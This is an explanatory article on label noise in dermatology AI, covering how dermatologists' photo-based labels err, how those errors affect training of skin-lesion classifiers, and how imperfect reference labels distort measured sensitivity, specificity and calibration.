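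That 17% is far higher than the 2.4% in the MelaFind trial. The MelaFind dermatologists' judgement of "definitely not melanoma" may be stricter than a confidence rating of 5 in another diagnosis. Doctors had also found every German lesion suspicious enough to remove, and 42% were melanomas, so the rate would be much lower among ordinary spots. Still, a confident "benign" label on a suspicious lesion cannot replace a biopsy.

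Confidence is a weaker guide to accuracy for readers who see only a picture than for the German dermatologists, who had the patient in front of them. Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma*, asked readers to rate their confidence in their diagnoses of biopsied spots on the face. Confident readers were right about whether a spot was malignant 78% of the time, compared with 61% for unconfident ones. When readers had to choose among six diagnoses, the figures fell to 53% and 40%.

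Experienced readers in that study were more confident but hardly more accurate. Those with more than eight years of dermoscopy experience gave confident answers 65% of the time, compared with 28% for those with less than a year, but their accuracy on the six diagnoses was 49%, compared with 48%. A confidence rating of 4 may therefore mean something quite different from one dermatologist to another, which is a good reason to use confidence only to rank a single reader's diagnoses, as in SCIN.

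Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, showed participants 50 ordinary photographs of biopsy-confirmed conditions without any history. Participants chose among three diagnoses for each photograph and stated their confidence as a percentage. Board-certified dermatologists' average confidence was 6.3 percentage points higher than their accuracy, a fairly small gap. But their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same dermatologist, the right answer had the higher confidence about two thirds of the time, excluding ties.

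Response time may be an equally useful clue to whether a label is right. The board-certified dermatologists in Helm's study were right about 80% of the time on their quickest answers and 50% on their slowest, which took about 24 seconds. A labelling tool can record response times automatically.

These studies mostly concern growths. About 30% of Helm's pictures showed inflammatory or pigment conditions, and the other two studies had almost none, so there is little evidence on what confidence ratings mean for rashes, which make up most of SCIN.

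Anyone collecting new labels can check dermatologists' confidence during collection. Liu and colleagues' tool explained only the two ends of its 1-to-5 confidence scale, so dermatologists had to decide for themselves what a 3 meant. A percentage can be checked directly, because diagnoses rated at 80% should be right about 80% of the time. The organisers can mix unmarked cases that have a biopsy, PCR or scraping result into each dermatologist's queue and compare the stated percentages with the results. They need such cases for each group of conditions, because a dermatologist who judges moles well may still be overconfident about ringworm.

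## Training a model on image labels

Pooling several dermatologists' answers removes their scattered mistakes but not the ones they share, so a network trained on image labels still learns from some wrong labels. How much this harms the network depends mainly on whether the mistakes are related to how the lesion looks.

### What a network learns from wrong labels

A network that separates melanomas from benign lesions estimates, for each look a lesion can have, how often lesions with that look carry the label "melanoma". It calls a lesion a melanoma if the estimate passes a cut-off, often 50%. When some labels are wrong, the estimate no longer equals the chance of melanoma. Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give the relation between the two:

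chance of a melanoma label = (1 − r0 − r1) × true chance of melanoma + r0

r0 is the chance that a benign lesion with a given appearance is labeled "melanoma", and r1 is the chance that a melanoma with the same appearance is labeled "benign".

If labellers get 20% of melanomas and 20% of benign lesions wrong, regardless of appearance, the chance that a lesion is labelled melanoma is 0.6 times its true chance of being melanoma, plus 0.2. A lesion with a true chance of 50% stays at 50%, and every lesion above 50% stays above it. The same holds for any constant error rate below 50% that is equal for both classes. With enough images, a flexible network trained on such labels would make the same decisions as one trained on correct labels.

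Labelling errors that depend on a lesion's appearance can change the decision. The numbers in this table are invented, and the last column shows what happens if labellers mistake 60% of pink melanomas for benign lesions and 5% of benign pink bumps for melanomas.

| Look of the lesion | True chance of melanoma | Chance of a melanoma label, 20% random errors | Chance of a melanoma label, pink melanomas often missed |
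|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular patch in several colours | 80% | 68% | 68% |
| Pink bump | 60% | 56% | 26% |
| Even brown spot | 5% | 23% | 23% |

A network trained on the labels in the last column classifies every pink bump as benign, although most are melanomas. More images with the same kind of labels would only make the estimate of 26% more precise.

In the extreme case, dermatologists label lesions from photographs alone. If two lesions look identical, a dermatologist is equally likely to call either one a melanoma, whatever a biopsy would show. For lesions with the same appearance, r0 and r1 therefore add up to 1, and the first term of the formula disappears, leaving only the rate at which dermatologists call such lesions melanoma. These labels are still useful because dermatologists say "melanoma" more often about lesions that are more dangerous. Given enough data, however, the network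 learns to copy the dermatologists. It may be more consistent than any one of them, but the labels contain no information that could correct the mistakes they share.

Melanoma software normally needs a cut-off well below 50%, because missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm. At low cut-offs, even random label errors cause problems. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a lesion with no chance of being a melanoma scores 20%, and one with a 10% chance scores 26%, so a doctor who checked everything scoring above 10% would check every lesion. If the error rates are constant and known, the user can recover the true chance by subtracting r0 from the score and dividing by 1 − r0 − r1. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that label errors don't change decisions at a 50% cut-off, even if the error rate varies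 with appearance, provided that for each appearance the rate is the same in both classes and below one half. At any other cut-off, the correction depends on the error rate for each appearance, which is normally unknown.

Random label errors also slow learning. If a type of lesion has an 80% chance of being melanoma, correct labels put the share of melanoma labels 30 percentage points above the 50% cut-off. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the share falls to 68%, only 18 points above the cut-off, and distinguishing that gap from chance takes nearly four times as many images. An error rate of about 35% raises the requirement to more than ten times as many.

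### An experiment with both kinds of label

*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct evidence on skin images. The study used 804 dermatoscopic images of biopsied lesions, 402 melanomas and 402 moles, from HAM10000 and the ISIC archive. Dermatologists at nine German university hospitals had read the images in online questionnaires for an earlier study, with about 21 readers per image. Junior dermatologists filled in 92 of the 144 questionnaires.

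Even with that many readers, the majority label was right for only 261 of the melanomas (64.9% sensitivity) and 266 of the moles (66.2% specificity). The error rates, 35.1% and 33.8%, are almost equal and below one half, so if the errors had been random, a network trained on enough images with majority labels would have made nearly the same decisions as one trained on biopsy labels.

The researchers trained ResNet-50, a network that had already learned to recognise everyday objects, on either the majority labels or the biopsy labels, then scored it against each set. They tested only on the 384 images from HAM10000 because that collection records which images show the same lesion, which let them keep any lesion from appearing in both training and test. In each round they tested on a quarter of those images and trained on the rest of the collection, and they ran the whole procedure ten times.

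| Training labels | Test labels | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Majority | 75.0% | 76.8% | 73.0% |
| Majority | Biopsy | 64.2% | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Biopsy | Majority | 64.5% | 64.3% | 64.8% |
| Biopsy | Biopsy | 73.8% | 76.0% | 71.9% |

With biopsy as the reference standard, training on majority labels lowered accuracy by almost ten percentage points. The network trained on these labels performed much like the dermatologists, whose majority label had a sensitivity of 71.8% and a specificity of 58.7% on the same 384 images.

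The biopsy-trained network's similarly low score of 64.5% against the majority labels is weak evidence of its quality, because those labels often differed from the biopsy results. On the test images, the majority label matched the biopsy for 135 of 188 melanomas and 115 of 196 moles, or 250 of 384 in all. A model that always agreed with the biopsy would therefore score only 65.1%.

That figure also helps show that the dermatologists' errors were systematic. If the errors had been unrelated to how the lesions looked, no network could have been expected to match the majority labels more than 65.1% of the time, because the images would have given no information about which labels were wrong. The network trained on majority labels matched 75.0% of them, so it must have learned to predict some of the dermatologists' mistakes.

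The published accuracies also imply how each network did on the images that the dermatologists misread. When the majority label and the biopsy agree, a network's answer is scored the same against both, so the difference between its two accuracies comes entirely from the 134 misread images. On each of those, its answer matches either the majority label or the biopsy, but not both.

| Test images | Trained on majority labels: correct by biopsy | Trained on biopsy labels: correct by biopsy |
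|---|---|---|
| 250 that the majority read correctly | 80% | 79% |
| 134 that the majority misread | 35% | 63% |

The two networks did equally well on lesions that the dermatologists read correctly. Biopsy labels helped only on lesions that the dermatologists misread, where the network trained on majority labels repeated their mistake about two-thirds of the time. A developer who can afford only a limited number of biopsy labels should therefore use them for the kinds of lesion that dermatologists tend to misread.

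### How far the result can be generalised

Hekler and colleagues tested one type of network on a small collection of images. They argue that common networks of that time perform similarly and that a larger collection would probably show the same pattern. The second claim is only partly safe. More images would average out any random errors in the labels, so the gap between training on image-based labels and training on biopsy-confirmed diagnoses might shrink. It should not disappear, because the network was clearly reproducing systematic errors.

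Doctors had found all 804 lesions suspicious enough to remove. On an ordinary mix of spots, dermatologists' labels would be wrong far less than a third of the time, and training on them would reduce accuracy less. The training and test images also came from related archives. If melanomas and moles tended to come from different clinics or cameras, the biopsy-trained network could have gained some accuracy from clues unrelated to the skin. Testing it at a new hospital would show whether it did.

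The biopsy labels contain errors too. Haggenmüller and colleagues' expert panel changed 14.9% of hospital diagnoses for lesions like these, so the dermatologists may have been right and the pathologist wrong about some of the 134 "misread" images.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly with a larger collection or a newer network. The closest later work comes from the same institute. In a 2026 poster, *Expert-Informed Melanoma Classification*, the German Cancer Research Center reports on networks trained with labels from eight pathologists. Some learned from the majority diagnosis, and others learned from soft labels, which keep the reviewers' uncertainty instead of reducing it to one answer. For dermatoscopic images, the choice made little difference:

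| Training labels | AUC on held-out cases | AUC on cases from eight hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Majority diagnosis | 0.923 | 0.900 |
| Soft labels | 0.913 | 0.908 |

The readers examined tissue, so this doesn't show whether soft labels would help when dermatologists judge photographs. The weighted lists in SCIN are soft labels based on dermatologists' judgments of photographs, so they could be used to test this.

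Biopsy labels don't always stop models from making the same mistakes. Cino and colleagues trained five networks on a collection in which many labels rest on biopsy, and all five misclassified the same hard images. Six dermatologists read 190 of those images, and their majority label usually disagreed with the reference too. Some images may not contain enough information to diagnose the lesion.

### Learning annotators' habits about skin tone

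Skin colour is part of how a lesion looks, so a network can also learn labelling habits that differ by skin tone. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues, October 2026) showed this for labels of visible signs, such as redness or scale. The study used SkinCon, a set of 3,230 clinical photographs in which dermatologists had marked which of 48 signs were present. Developers use such labels to build models that explain a diagnosis by naming the signs it is based on.

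After removing near-duplicate pictures, the researchers compared light skin (types I–II) with dark skin (types V–VI) within the same disease. The odds that annotators marked redness were 0.17 times as high on dark skin. At that ratio, if they marked redness in 60% of the light-skinned pictures of a disease, they would mark it in about 20% of the dark-skinned ones. Annotators marked dark patches and pale patches more often on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 and 4.5. Raised bumps and scale, which don't depend on colour, showed no clear difference.

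The researchers then trained a network on these labels without giving it skin type data. On images not used in training, the network's odds ratio for redness was 0.25. When they converted its scores to yes-or-no answers, the ratio was 0.17, the same as the annotators'. Developers therefore can't assume that a model trained without skin type data will treat all skin tones alike.

Annotators may have been right to record more dark marks on dark skin, because inflammation leaves them there more often. Missed redness is the most plausible explanation for the low redness figure, since redness is harder to see on dark skin, but Li and colleagues could not confirm it. They looked for captions by other dermatologists that mentioned redness where SkinCon's labels did not. These captions were no more common for dark skin, but the comparison covered only 109 images and the caption writers had seen the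 same photographs. Only 242 images in the cleaned set showed dark skin.

Software that searches for wrong labels gave little help. Three such detectors were tested on finding images where a caption mentioned redness and SkinCon did not. Their AUCs were 0.48, 0.63 and 0.65, compared with 0.72 for a simple rule that used only the name of the disease. The rule may have had an unfair advantage, because the caption writers could have mentioned redness when they expected it from the diagnosis. But one detector also flagged "redness present" labels as suspect three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, and "redness absent" labels only about half as often. Automatically following its suggestions would probably widen the gap in redness labels between dark and light skin.

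The study covers signs, but readers can have the same kind of habit when they make diagnoses. The three Stanford readers of Diverse Dermatology Images called benign lesions malignant about twice as often on light skin as on dark skin, and a network trained on their labels would probably learn to do the same.

### Training on many image labels, then on fewer biopsies

Image labels can still be useful early in training. A network needs many pictures to learn to recognise colours, borders and textures, and mostly correct labels may be enough for that. The developer can then fine-tune the network on a smaller set of biopsy-confirmed cases, whose labels are more reliable.

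The closest dermatology evidence is Daneshjou's fine-tuning experiment, in which further training on a few hundred biopsied lesions raised a model's AUC on dark skin from 0.50 to 0.74. This shows the value of the biopsied cases but not of the labels the model had learned from earlier, because the researchers did not compare the model with a network trained on the biopsied cases alone. A direct test would train one network on image labels only, one on biopsy labels only and one on image labels followed by biopsy labels, then score all three on the same biopsied lesions. There seems to be no such published experiment for skin.

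Developers increasingly start training without diagnostic labels, which avoids labelling errors at that stage. In self-supervised pretraining, a network learns from the pictures themselves, for example by filling in hidden parts. *ADAPT* (2026) cites earlier research in which such pretraining on unlabelled medical images led to better classification of skin conditions and chest X-rays than starting from a network trained on everyday photographs. ADAPT continues the pretraining of an existing network on unlabelled images from one public skin archive, using a single graphics processor. *DermINO* (2025) was pretrained on 432,776 images from public datasets, the web and a hospital. The network still learns from whatever mix of skin tones and diseases the collection contains.

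Many public collections suit a two-stage approach because they mix image-based and biopsy-confirmed labels. In *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina*, for example, 58% of the lesions, including all the cancers, have a biopsy result, and the treating dermatologist or a group of experts labeled the rest. A developer could train on all the lesions and then fine-tune on the biopsied ones. However, if the only benign lesions used for fine-tuning are ones that looked suspicious enough to biopsy, the model could raise too many alarms on ordinary moles, so the developer should add some moles with long follow-up.

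Very large collections of unbiopsied lesions labeled benign may include undiagnosed cancers. In SLICE-3D, every cancer label rests on pathology, so r0 is close to zero and a lesion's score is roughly its true chance of cancer multiplied by 1 − r1. If a quarter of the cancers had no biopsy on record, a lesion with an 80% chance of cancer would score about 60%. The ranking of lesions would stay the same if the unrecorded cancers looked like the recorded ones. But cancers that nobody biopsied are likely to be those that looked harmless, so a network would learn to rank similar cancers lower. Known cancers are also scarce. *Hybrid Ensemble of Segmentation-Assisted Classification and GBDT for Skin Cancer Detection* (2025) added 30,228 synthetic malignant lesions to the 393 real ones in SLICE-3D.

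For rashes with no independent test, such as acne, there may be no better labels to fine-tune on than image-based ones. For eczema, skin scraping results could partly serve the purpose that biopsies serve for moles, because the network could learn from them which scaly patches are ringworm.

### Training methods that tolerate errors

Several training methods are designed to limit the harm from wrong labels without new diagnoses. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) compared ten of them on seven medical datasets. The skin dataset was DermaMNIST, a version of HAM10000 with seven diagnoses. To imitate human mistakes, they trained a network on correct labels and used its predictions to choose the wrong ones, so that a mislabeled lesion was most likely to get the label of a diagnosis it resembled.

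The table shows the share of test images that plain training and four of these methods classified correctly. "Stopped early" means the researchers used the version of the network that did best on a separate set of images, whose labels also contained errors. "Full training" is the average accuracy over the last rounds of training.

| Method | 20% wrong labels, stopped early | 20%, full training | 50% wrong labels, stopped early | 50%, full training |
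|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 81% | 80% | 67% | 55% |
| CDR | 82% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| Co-teaching | 74% | 73% | 66% | 66% |
| DISC | 80% | 79% | 69% | 68% |
| DivideMix | 72% | 67% | 67% | 67% |

CDR, which restricts the parts of the network that tend to memorise errors, was slightly better than plain training at 20%. The other three methods, which try to select the images whose labels are probably right, were all worse than plain training at 20%. Ma and colleagues found that these three methods beat plain training at 50%, but only after full training. Stopping early brought plain training to about the same level, because networks tend to learn general patterns first and memorise individual mistakes later.

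The scores at 50% are also less impressive than they look, because about 67% of the images in HAM10000 are moles and a program that answered "mole" every time would do about as well as most of the methods. *No Unique Minimizer, No Problem* (2026) shows the same problem with correct labels. Three of the noise-tolerant training formulas it tested scored 66.9% on DermaMNIST, almost exactly the share of moles, while the standard formula scored 73.2%.

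Methods that select images whose labels seem correct harm recognition of rare diagnoses most. Co-teaching trains two networks together, each on the images whose labels the other predicts most easily. The label of a rare disease is hard to predict at first even when it is right, so the method treats the image as probably mislabelled. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with 20% wrong labels, co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled image of two rare classes early in training and then recognised none of the test images from those classes. In a dermatology dataset, the discarded images could easily be those of lymphomas or pink melanomas.

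The benchmark did not include real mistakes by dermatologists, since its three datasets with real labelling errors contained images of eyes and chests. Many other tests are even less realistic because they flip labels at random. *Architectural Robustness to Label Noise Using Variational Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports strong results on random errors, but describes errors that depend on an image's visual ambiguity as a more realistic model of clinical mistakes. For now, the safest choices for skin images are to stop training early and check accuracy separately for each diagnosis.

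Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, prove that when label errors depend on the image, reliable learning is impossible without either some correct labels or strong assumptions about the errors. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that even when errors don't depend on the image, labels with unknown error rates determine the best decision only if there are two equally common classes. The right cut-off is then the overall share of "melanoma" labels. Melanomas make up far fewer than half of the spots seen in a clinic, so the developer has to measure the error rates.

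With only 100 biopsied melanomas and 100 biopsied benign lesions, a developer could estimate error rates of around a third to within about ten percentage points. Those rates would apply only to lesions that doctors consider suspicious enough to biopsy. Separate estimates for light and dark skin, or for pink and brown lesions, would need about that many cases for each group.

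## Testing a model against image labels

A network trained on dermatologists' labels learns some of their mistakes, and those mistakes count as correct when the test uses the same kind of labels. If the model recognises a melanoma that the dermatologists took for a mole, its answer counts as wrong. The score therefore measures how often the model agrees with the people who labelled the test, which can be very different from how often it is right.

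### The arithmetic of an imperfect reference

Suppose a panel of dermatologists labels every test lesion "melanoma" or "benign" from photographs, and the tester treats those labels as the truth. The model's apparent sensitivity is then the share of the panel's melanomas that it flags. Some of those lesions are melanomas, and others are benign lesions that the panel got wrong. If the model's errors are unrelated to the panel's, the model flags the melanomas at its true sensitivity and the benign lesions at its false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus its true specificity. This gives

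apparent sensitivity = V × true sensitivity + (1 − V) × (1 − true specificity)

V is the share of the panel's melanoma labels that are right. It depends on the panel's own sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp), and on the prevalence (p), which is the share of test lesions that are melanomas:

V = p × Se ÷ [p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)]

The same reasoning gives the apparent specificity, where W is the share of the panel's benign labels that are right:

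apparent specificity = W × true specificity + (1 − W) × (1 − true sensitivity)

W = (1 − p) × Sp ÷ [(1 − p) × Sp + p × (1 − Se)]

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives formulas for the same problem, also assuming unrelated errors.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 lesions, 10 are melanomas. The panel has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. On average, it labels 9 of the 10 melanomas correctly, but it also labels 5% of the 990 benign lesions, or 49.5, as melanomas. V, the share of its melanoma labels that are correct, is therefore 9 out of 58.5, or 15.4%.

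A perfect model flags only the 10 melanomas. It matches 9 of the panel's 58.5 melanoma labels, so its apparent sensitivity is about 15%. Its apparent specificity is 99.9%.

A model with a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 90% has an apparent sensitivity of about 21%. This is higher than the perfect model's, because some of the worse model's false alarms fall on benign lesions that the panel also mislabelled. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, since the perfect model agrees with the panel on 95% of the lesions and a program that called every lesion benign would agree on 94%.

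The distortion depends heavily on prevalence. With the same panel, the perfect model's apparent sensitivity would be 67% if a tenth of the lesions were melanomas and 95% if half were. If half were, its apparent specificity would also fall to 90%, because a tenth of the lesions the panel labeled benign would be melanomas. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* plots this effect for a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%. If the reference is 90% sensitive and specific, the formula gives that classifier an apparent sensitivity of 50% when 10% of cases are positive and 68% when 30% are.

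A balanced test set does not help if the dermatologists labeling it are often wrong. Half of the lesions in Hekler's experiment were melanomas, but a model that always agreed with the biopsy would have scored only 65% against the dermatologists' majority label.

### When the model makes the panel's mistakes

The formulas do not hold if the model and the panel tend to be wrong about the same lesions. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* describes the assumption of unrelated errors as reasonable when the two tests work by different mechanisms, as a blood test and a scan might. But a model and a dermatologist looking at the same photograph both rely on its colours and shapes. Cino and colleagues found that experienced dermatologists did badly on the images that five networks got wrong, so some shared errors are likely in dermatology.

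The table returns to the invented test of 1,000 lesions and compares four models.

| Model | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 15% | 99.9% |
| Good, with errors unrelated to the panel's | 80% | 90% | 21% | 90% |
| Equally good, but repeats all the panel's errors and adds some | 80% | 90% | 98% | 95% |
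| Exact copy of the panel | 90% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The second and third models are equally accurate, but their apparent sensitivities are 21% and 98%. The model that copies the panel scores perfectly against the panel's labels, although it misses a melanoma and raises about 50 false alarms. A model trained on labels from the same group of dermatologists is likely to resemble the third or fourth model more than the second.

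Even a moderate overlap in errors can inflate a test's measured sensitivity. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference detects half of the infected patients and has no false positives. A new test with a true sensitivity of 80% would have a measured sensitivity of 80% if its errors were unrelated to the reference's, but 96% if the two tests tended to detect the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4.

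The choice of reference labels can also change whether AI appears to help people. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 adolescents without medical training labelled medical images with and without AI assistance. The apparent benefit depended strongly on whether the researchers scored them against the dataset's original labels or those of a new panel of radiologists. The researchers had chosen images on which the model's errors against the original labels were balanced, so the result reflects the scoring and gives little information about the direction in which the model would normally err.

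### Working back to the true accuracy

If the panel's sensitivity and specificity are known and its errors are unrelated to the model's, a tester can reverse the formulas. The true sensitivity is

(B − (1 − Sp) × M) ÷ (R − (1 − Sp))

where B is the share of lesions that both the model and the panel call melanoma, M is the share that the model does, and R is the share that the panel does. For the perfect model in the invented test, B is 0.9%, M is 1% and R is 5.85%. With the panel's specificity at 95%, the result is 0.85 ÷ 0.85, or 100%, as it should be.

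Nobody knows the panel's specificity exactly. If the tester assumes it is 96%, the formula gives the perfect model a sensitivity of 46%. If the tester assumes 94.5%, the formula gives an impossible 241%. Measuring a specificity of 95% to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 lesions known to be benign. The correction is much more stable when the disease is common, but skin cancer is rare in screening.

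*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* compares several correction methods. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes one that uses kappa when both the test and the reference depend on experts' unreliable readings. In such cases, uncorrected sensitivity and specificity are too low. But kappa cannot detect a mistake that all the experts make.

Latent-class models, such as the Dawid–Skene method for combining labels, use no reference. A tester can add the AI model being tested as one more reader.

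Yes-or-no answers from two readers are not enough to estimate the prevalence and each reader's sensitivity and specificity. The answers can combine in four ways, which gives three independent numbers for five unknowns. Three readers give seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough if their errors are unrelated, but leaves no extra numbers to test whether they are. A fourth reader gives 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so the tester can allow for some shared errors.

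A mistake that every reader makes will still escape, and the latent-class model will then overestimate everyone's sensitivity.

In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, Olayinka (2026) estimated how often a program would agree with a future reader, without treating any reader as correct. The study compared the program's decisions about 1,144 spots on breast-cancer slides with those of five readers, who worked both with and without software suggestions. The program and the readers agreed on about 55% of decisions in both conditions. For readers without suggestions, the estimate ranged from 42% to 65%, depending on the assumptions made about shared errors and other features of the data. The difference between the two conditions stayed close to zero in most analyses.

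Comparing two skin models can be more reliable than relying on their absolute figures, but only if both share the panel's errors to a similar degree. The second and third models in the table do not share them to a similar degree.

### Biopsying part of the test set

For cancers, a tester can replace some of the panel's labels with pathology results. The cheapest plan is to biopsy every lesion that the panel calls melanoma. In the invented test, that means 58 or 59 biopsies, which find 9 of the 10 melanomas. The perfect model's apparent sensitivity rises from 15% to 100%. Its apparent specificity is 99.9% because the panel missed the tenth melanoma, so the model's correct flag on it counts as a false alarm.

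This removes the panel's false positives but leaves verification bias. The model that copies the panel also scores 100%, because nobody looked for the melanoma that the panel missed.

A better plan is to biopsy every lesion that either the panel or the model flags. For the good model with its own errors, that raises the number of biopsies to about 153. Some melanomas may still be missed by both, so neither sensitivity can be calculated, but their ratio can, because both sensitivities are divided by the same total number of melanomas. If the model finds 8 melanomas and the panel finds 9, the model is 8/9 as sensitive as the panel, however many they both missed. This allows a fair comparison with dermatologists, provided the pathologists don't know whether the panel, the model or both flagged a lesion.

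Most of the extra biopsies in this plan would be of lesions that only an untested model had flagged. Monitoring the least suspicious of these lesions with repeated photographs would be easier to justify to patients. The test also needs far more than 1,000 lesions. A model that finds 9 of 10 melanomas could plausibly have a true sensitivity from 56% to nearly 100%.

Pathology labels are imperfect too. *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test* strictly defines a gold standard as 100% sensitive and 100% specific. Haggenmüller and colleagues found that pathologists disagree with one another, so biopsy does not meet that definition. The same arithmetic applies to early melanomas, with the pathologist's label in place of the panel's.

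### Scoring against many plausible references

For rashes, a biopsy often can't settle the diagnosis, and dermatologists disagree. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, developed a way to score a model without assuming that dermatologists' labels give one certain answer. They used data from Google's teledermatology study, divided into 12,335 cases for training, 1,951 for tuning and 1,939 for testing. Each case had ranked lists of diagnoses from at least three dermatologists, chosen from what became a set of 419 conditions.

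The usual procedure combines the lists in a weighted vote, treats the winning diagnosis as correct and counts how often the model's list contains it. Stutz and colleagues instead use a four-step method to examine which other diagnoses the same lists could reasonably support.

1. Build a statistical model of how much weight each condition deserves, given the dermatologists' lists. A "reliability" setting controls how far to trust those lists.
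2. Draw 1,000 sets of weights from that model. The draws are close together when the dermatologists agree and far apart when they don't.
3. Note which condition has the most weight in each draw. The share of draws won by the most frequent winner is the case's annotation certainty.
4. Score the model by the share of draws whose winner is on its list, and average over all cases. Stutz and colleagues call the result uncertainty-adjusted accuracy.

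They tried two statistical models for the first step. One scatters the weights around the result of the usual weighted vote. The other, Plackett–Luce, assumes that each dermatologist lists conditions one at a time, choosing among those remaining with probabilities proportional to their weights. A condition with a weight of 0.5 has a 50% chance of being picked first. If a condition with a weight of 0.3 is picked first instead, the 0.5 condition has a 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or 71%, chance of being picked second.

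In one of their cases, six dermatologists looked at photographs of a lesion. Five listed melanoma as a possible diagnosis, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. Haemangioma was ranked higher, so it wins the weighted vote by about 0.33 to 0.27. The usual procedure gives Model A full marks for including haemangioma in its top three diagnoses, even though it left out melanoma. With the new method, Model A scores 0.70 or 0.52, depending on the statistical model. Model B, which listed both conditions, scores 1.00 or 0.99.

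Annotation certainty was well below 1 for at least a quarter of the test cases. The usual procedure typically overestimated accuracy. At a medium reliability setting, a model's top-3 accuracy varied by up to four percentage points across draws. Sampling error with 1,939 cases adds one or two points either way, so a two-point lead is a poor reason to prefer one model unless it holds across draws.

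Stutz and colleagues also tried a stricter measure, which requires the model's top two or three diagnoses to be the same set as the top two or three in the draw. Scores dropped sharply, and the four models they compared ranked in a different order. The models were much worse at predicting which conditions dermatologists ranked second and third. A nearly random third entry could alarm or mislead a patient who sees the whole list.

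Grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk reduced the uncertainty but left many cases unclear. The panel in the example could not choose between haemangioma and melanoma, which call for very different advice. This uncertainty makes accuracy on high-risk cases, a popular metric, less reliable, because which cases count as high-risk depends on which labels are drawn.

Some of the disagreement between labellers comes from carelessness or inexperience, and adding labellers would reduce it. The rest comes from photographs that don't show enough to settle the diagnosis. Two dermatologists who reviewed the most uncertain cases attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to labellers' mistakes. If they are right, adding labellers would give a better estimate of how opinion is divided but would seldom produce agreement.

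The method has two limits. The tester has to choose the reliability setting, and the score changes with it, so Stutz and colleagues report results over a range of settings. The draws also vary only where the dermatologists disagreed. If all six had called a pink melanoma a haemangioma, annotation certainty would have been high and the model would have scored well for repeating the mistake. The researchers acknowledge that their estimates may not approach the truth even with unlimited readers. The range of scores is therefore a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

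A tester with a small dataset can score the model against each dermatologist separately, and then against random subsets of the panel. This shows roughly how much the result depends on who labelled the images, and it needs no statistical model.

### Giving disputed cases partial credit

For a yes-or-no question such as "malignant or benign?", a tester can use the share of readers who said yes as the label. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* describes a version of the AUC that uses such labels. The ordinary AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one. In the "soft" version, a lesion that two of three readers call malignant counts as two thirds of a malignant lesion and one third of a benign one.

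In an invented example, all three readers call lesion X malignant, two call lesion Y malignant and none calls lesion Z malignant. One model ranks the lesions X, Y, Z and another ranks them Y, X, Z. By majority label, X and Y are both malignant, so both models have an AUC of 1. The soft AUC is 0.90 for the first model and 0.75 for the second, which ranks Y above X even though the readers disagreed about Y and agreed about X. No model could have a soft AUC above 0.90 on these three lesions, so soft AUCs from different test sets are not comparable.

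The paper's skin experiment used students' ratings of how asymmetrical, irregular and multicoloured lesions looked. Switching to soft scores changed which of four networks did best on some of these features. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the ratings in all their datasets, the soft scores also gave more consistent rankings of the networks. Because the skin ratings came from students and describe visible features, the experiment shows that the choice of score matters but not which network a dermatologist should use. The paper recommends reporting both kinds of score.

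### Confidence figures that fit the vote

Many models give a percentage confidence with each diagnosis. A model is calibrated if, for example, the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Developers usually adjust the percentages after training, using a set of labelled cases. If those labels are majority votes, the adjusted percentages can be misleading.

Suppose seven of ten dermatologists would call each of 100 similar spots a mole and three would call it a melanoma. The majority label is "mole" for all 100, so a model adjusted to match these labels should report nearly 100% confidence in "mole". But another dermatologist would say "melanoma" 30% of the time.

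*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* demonstrates this with simulated data, in which one of three groups of cases has such a 70–30 split. Temperature scaling, the standard adjustment, divides a model's raw scores by a single number to raise or lower its confidence. It cut calibration error against majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the error against individual annotators' answers from 6.26% to 9.64%.

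The remedy is to adjust the model to the spread of readers' answers. On four datasets, one such method cut the error by 55% to 87% compared with temperature scaling. The two skin datasets used simulated dermatologists, so the size of the gain in real dermatology is unknown. Using one randomly chosen reader's answer per case worked as well as using the full spread. The paper's "true label" is the answer of a randomly chosen annotator, which can be wrong.

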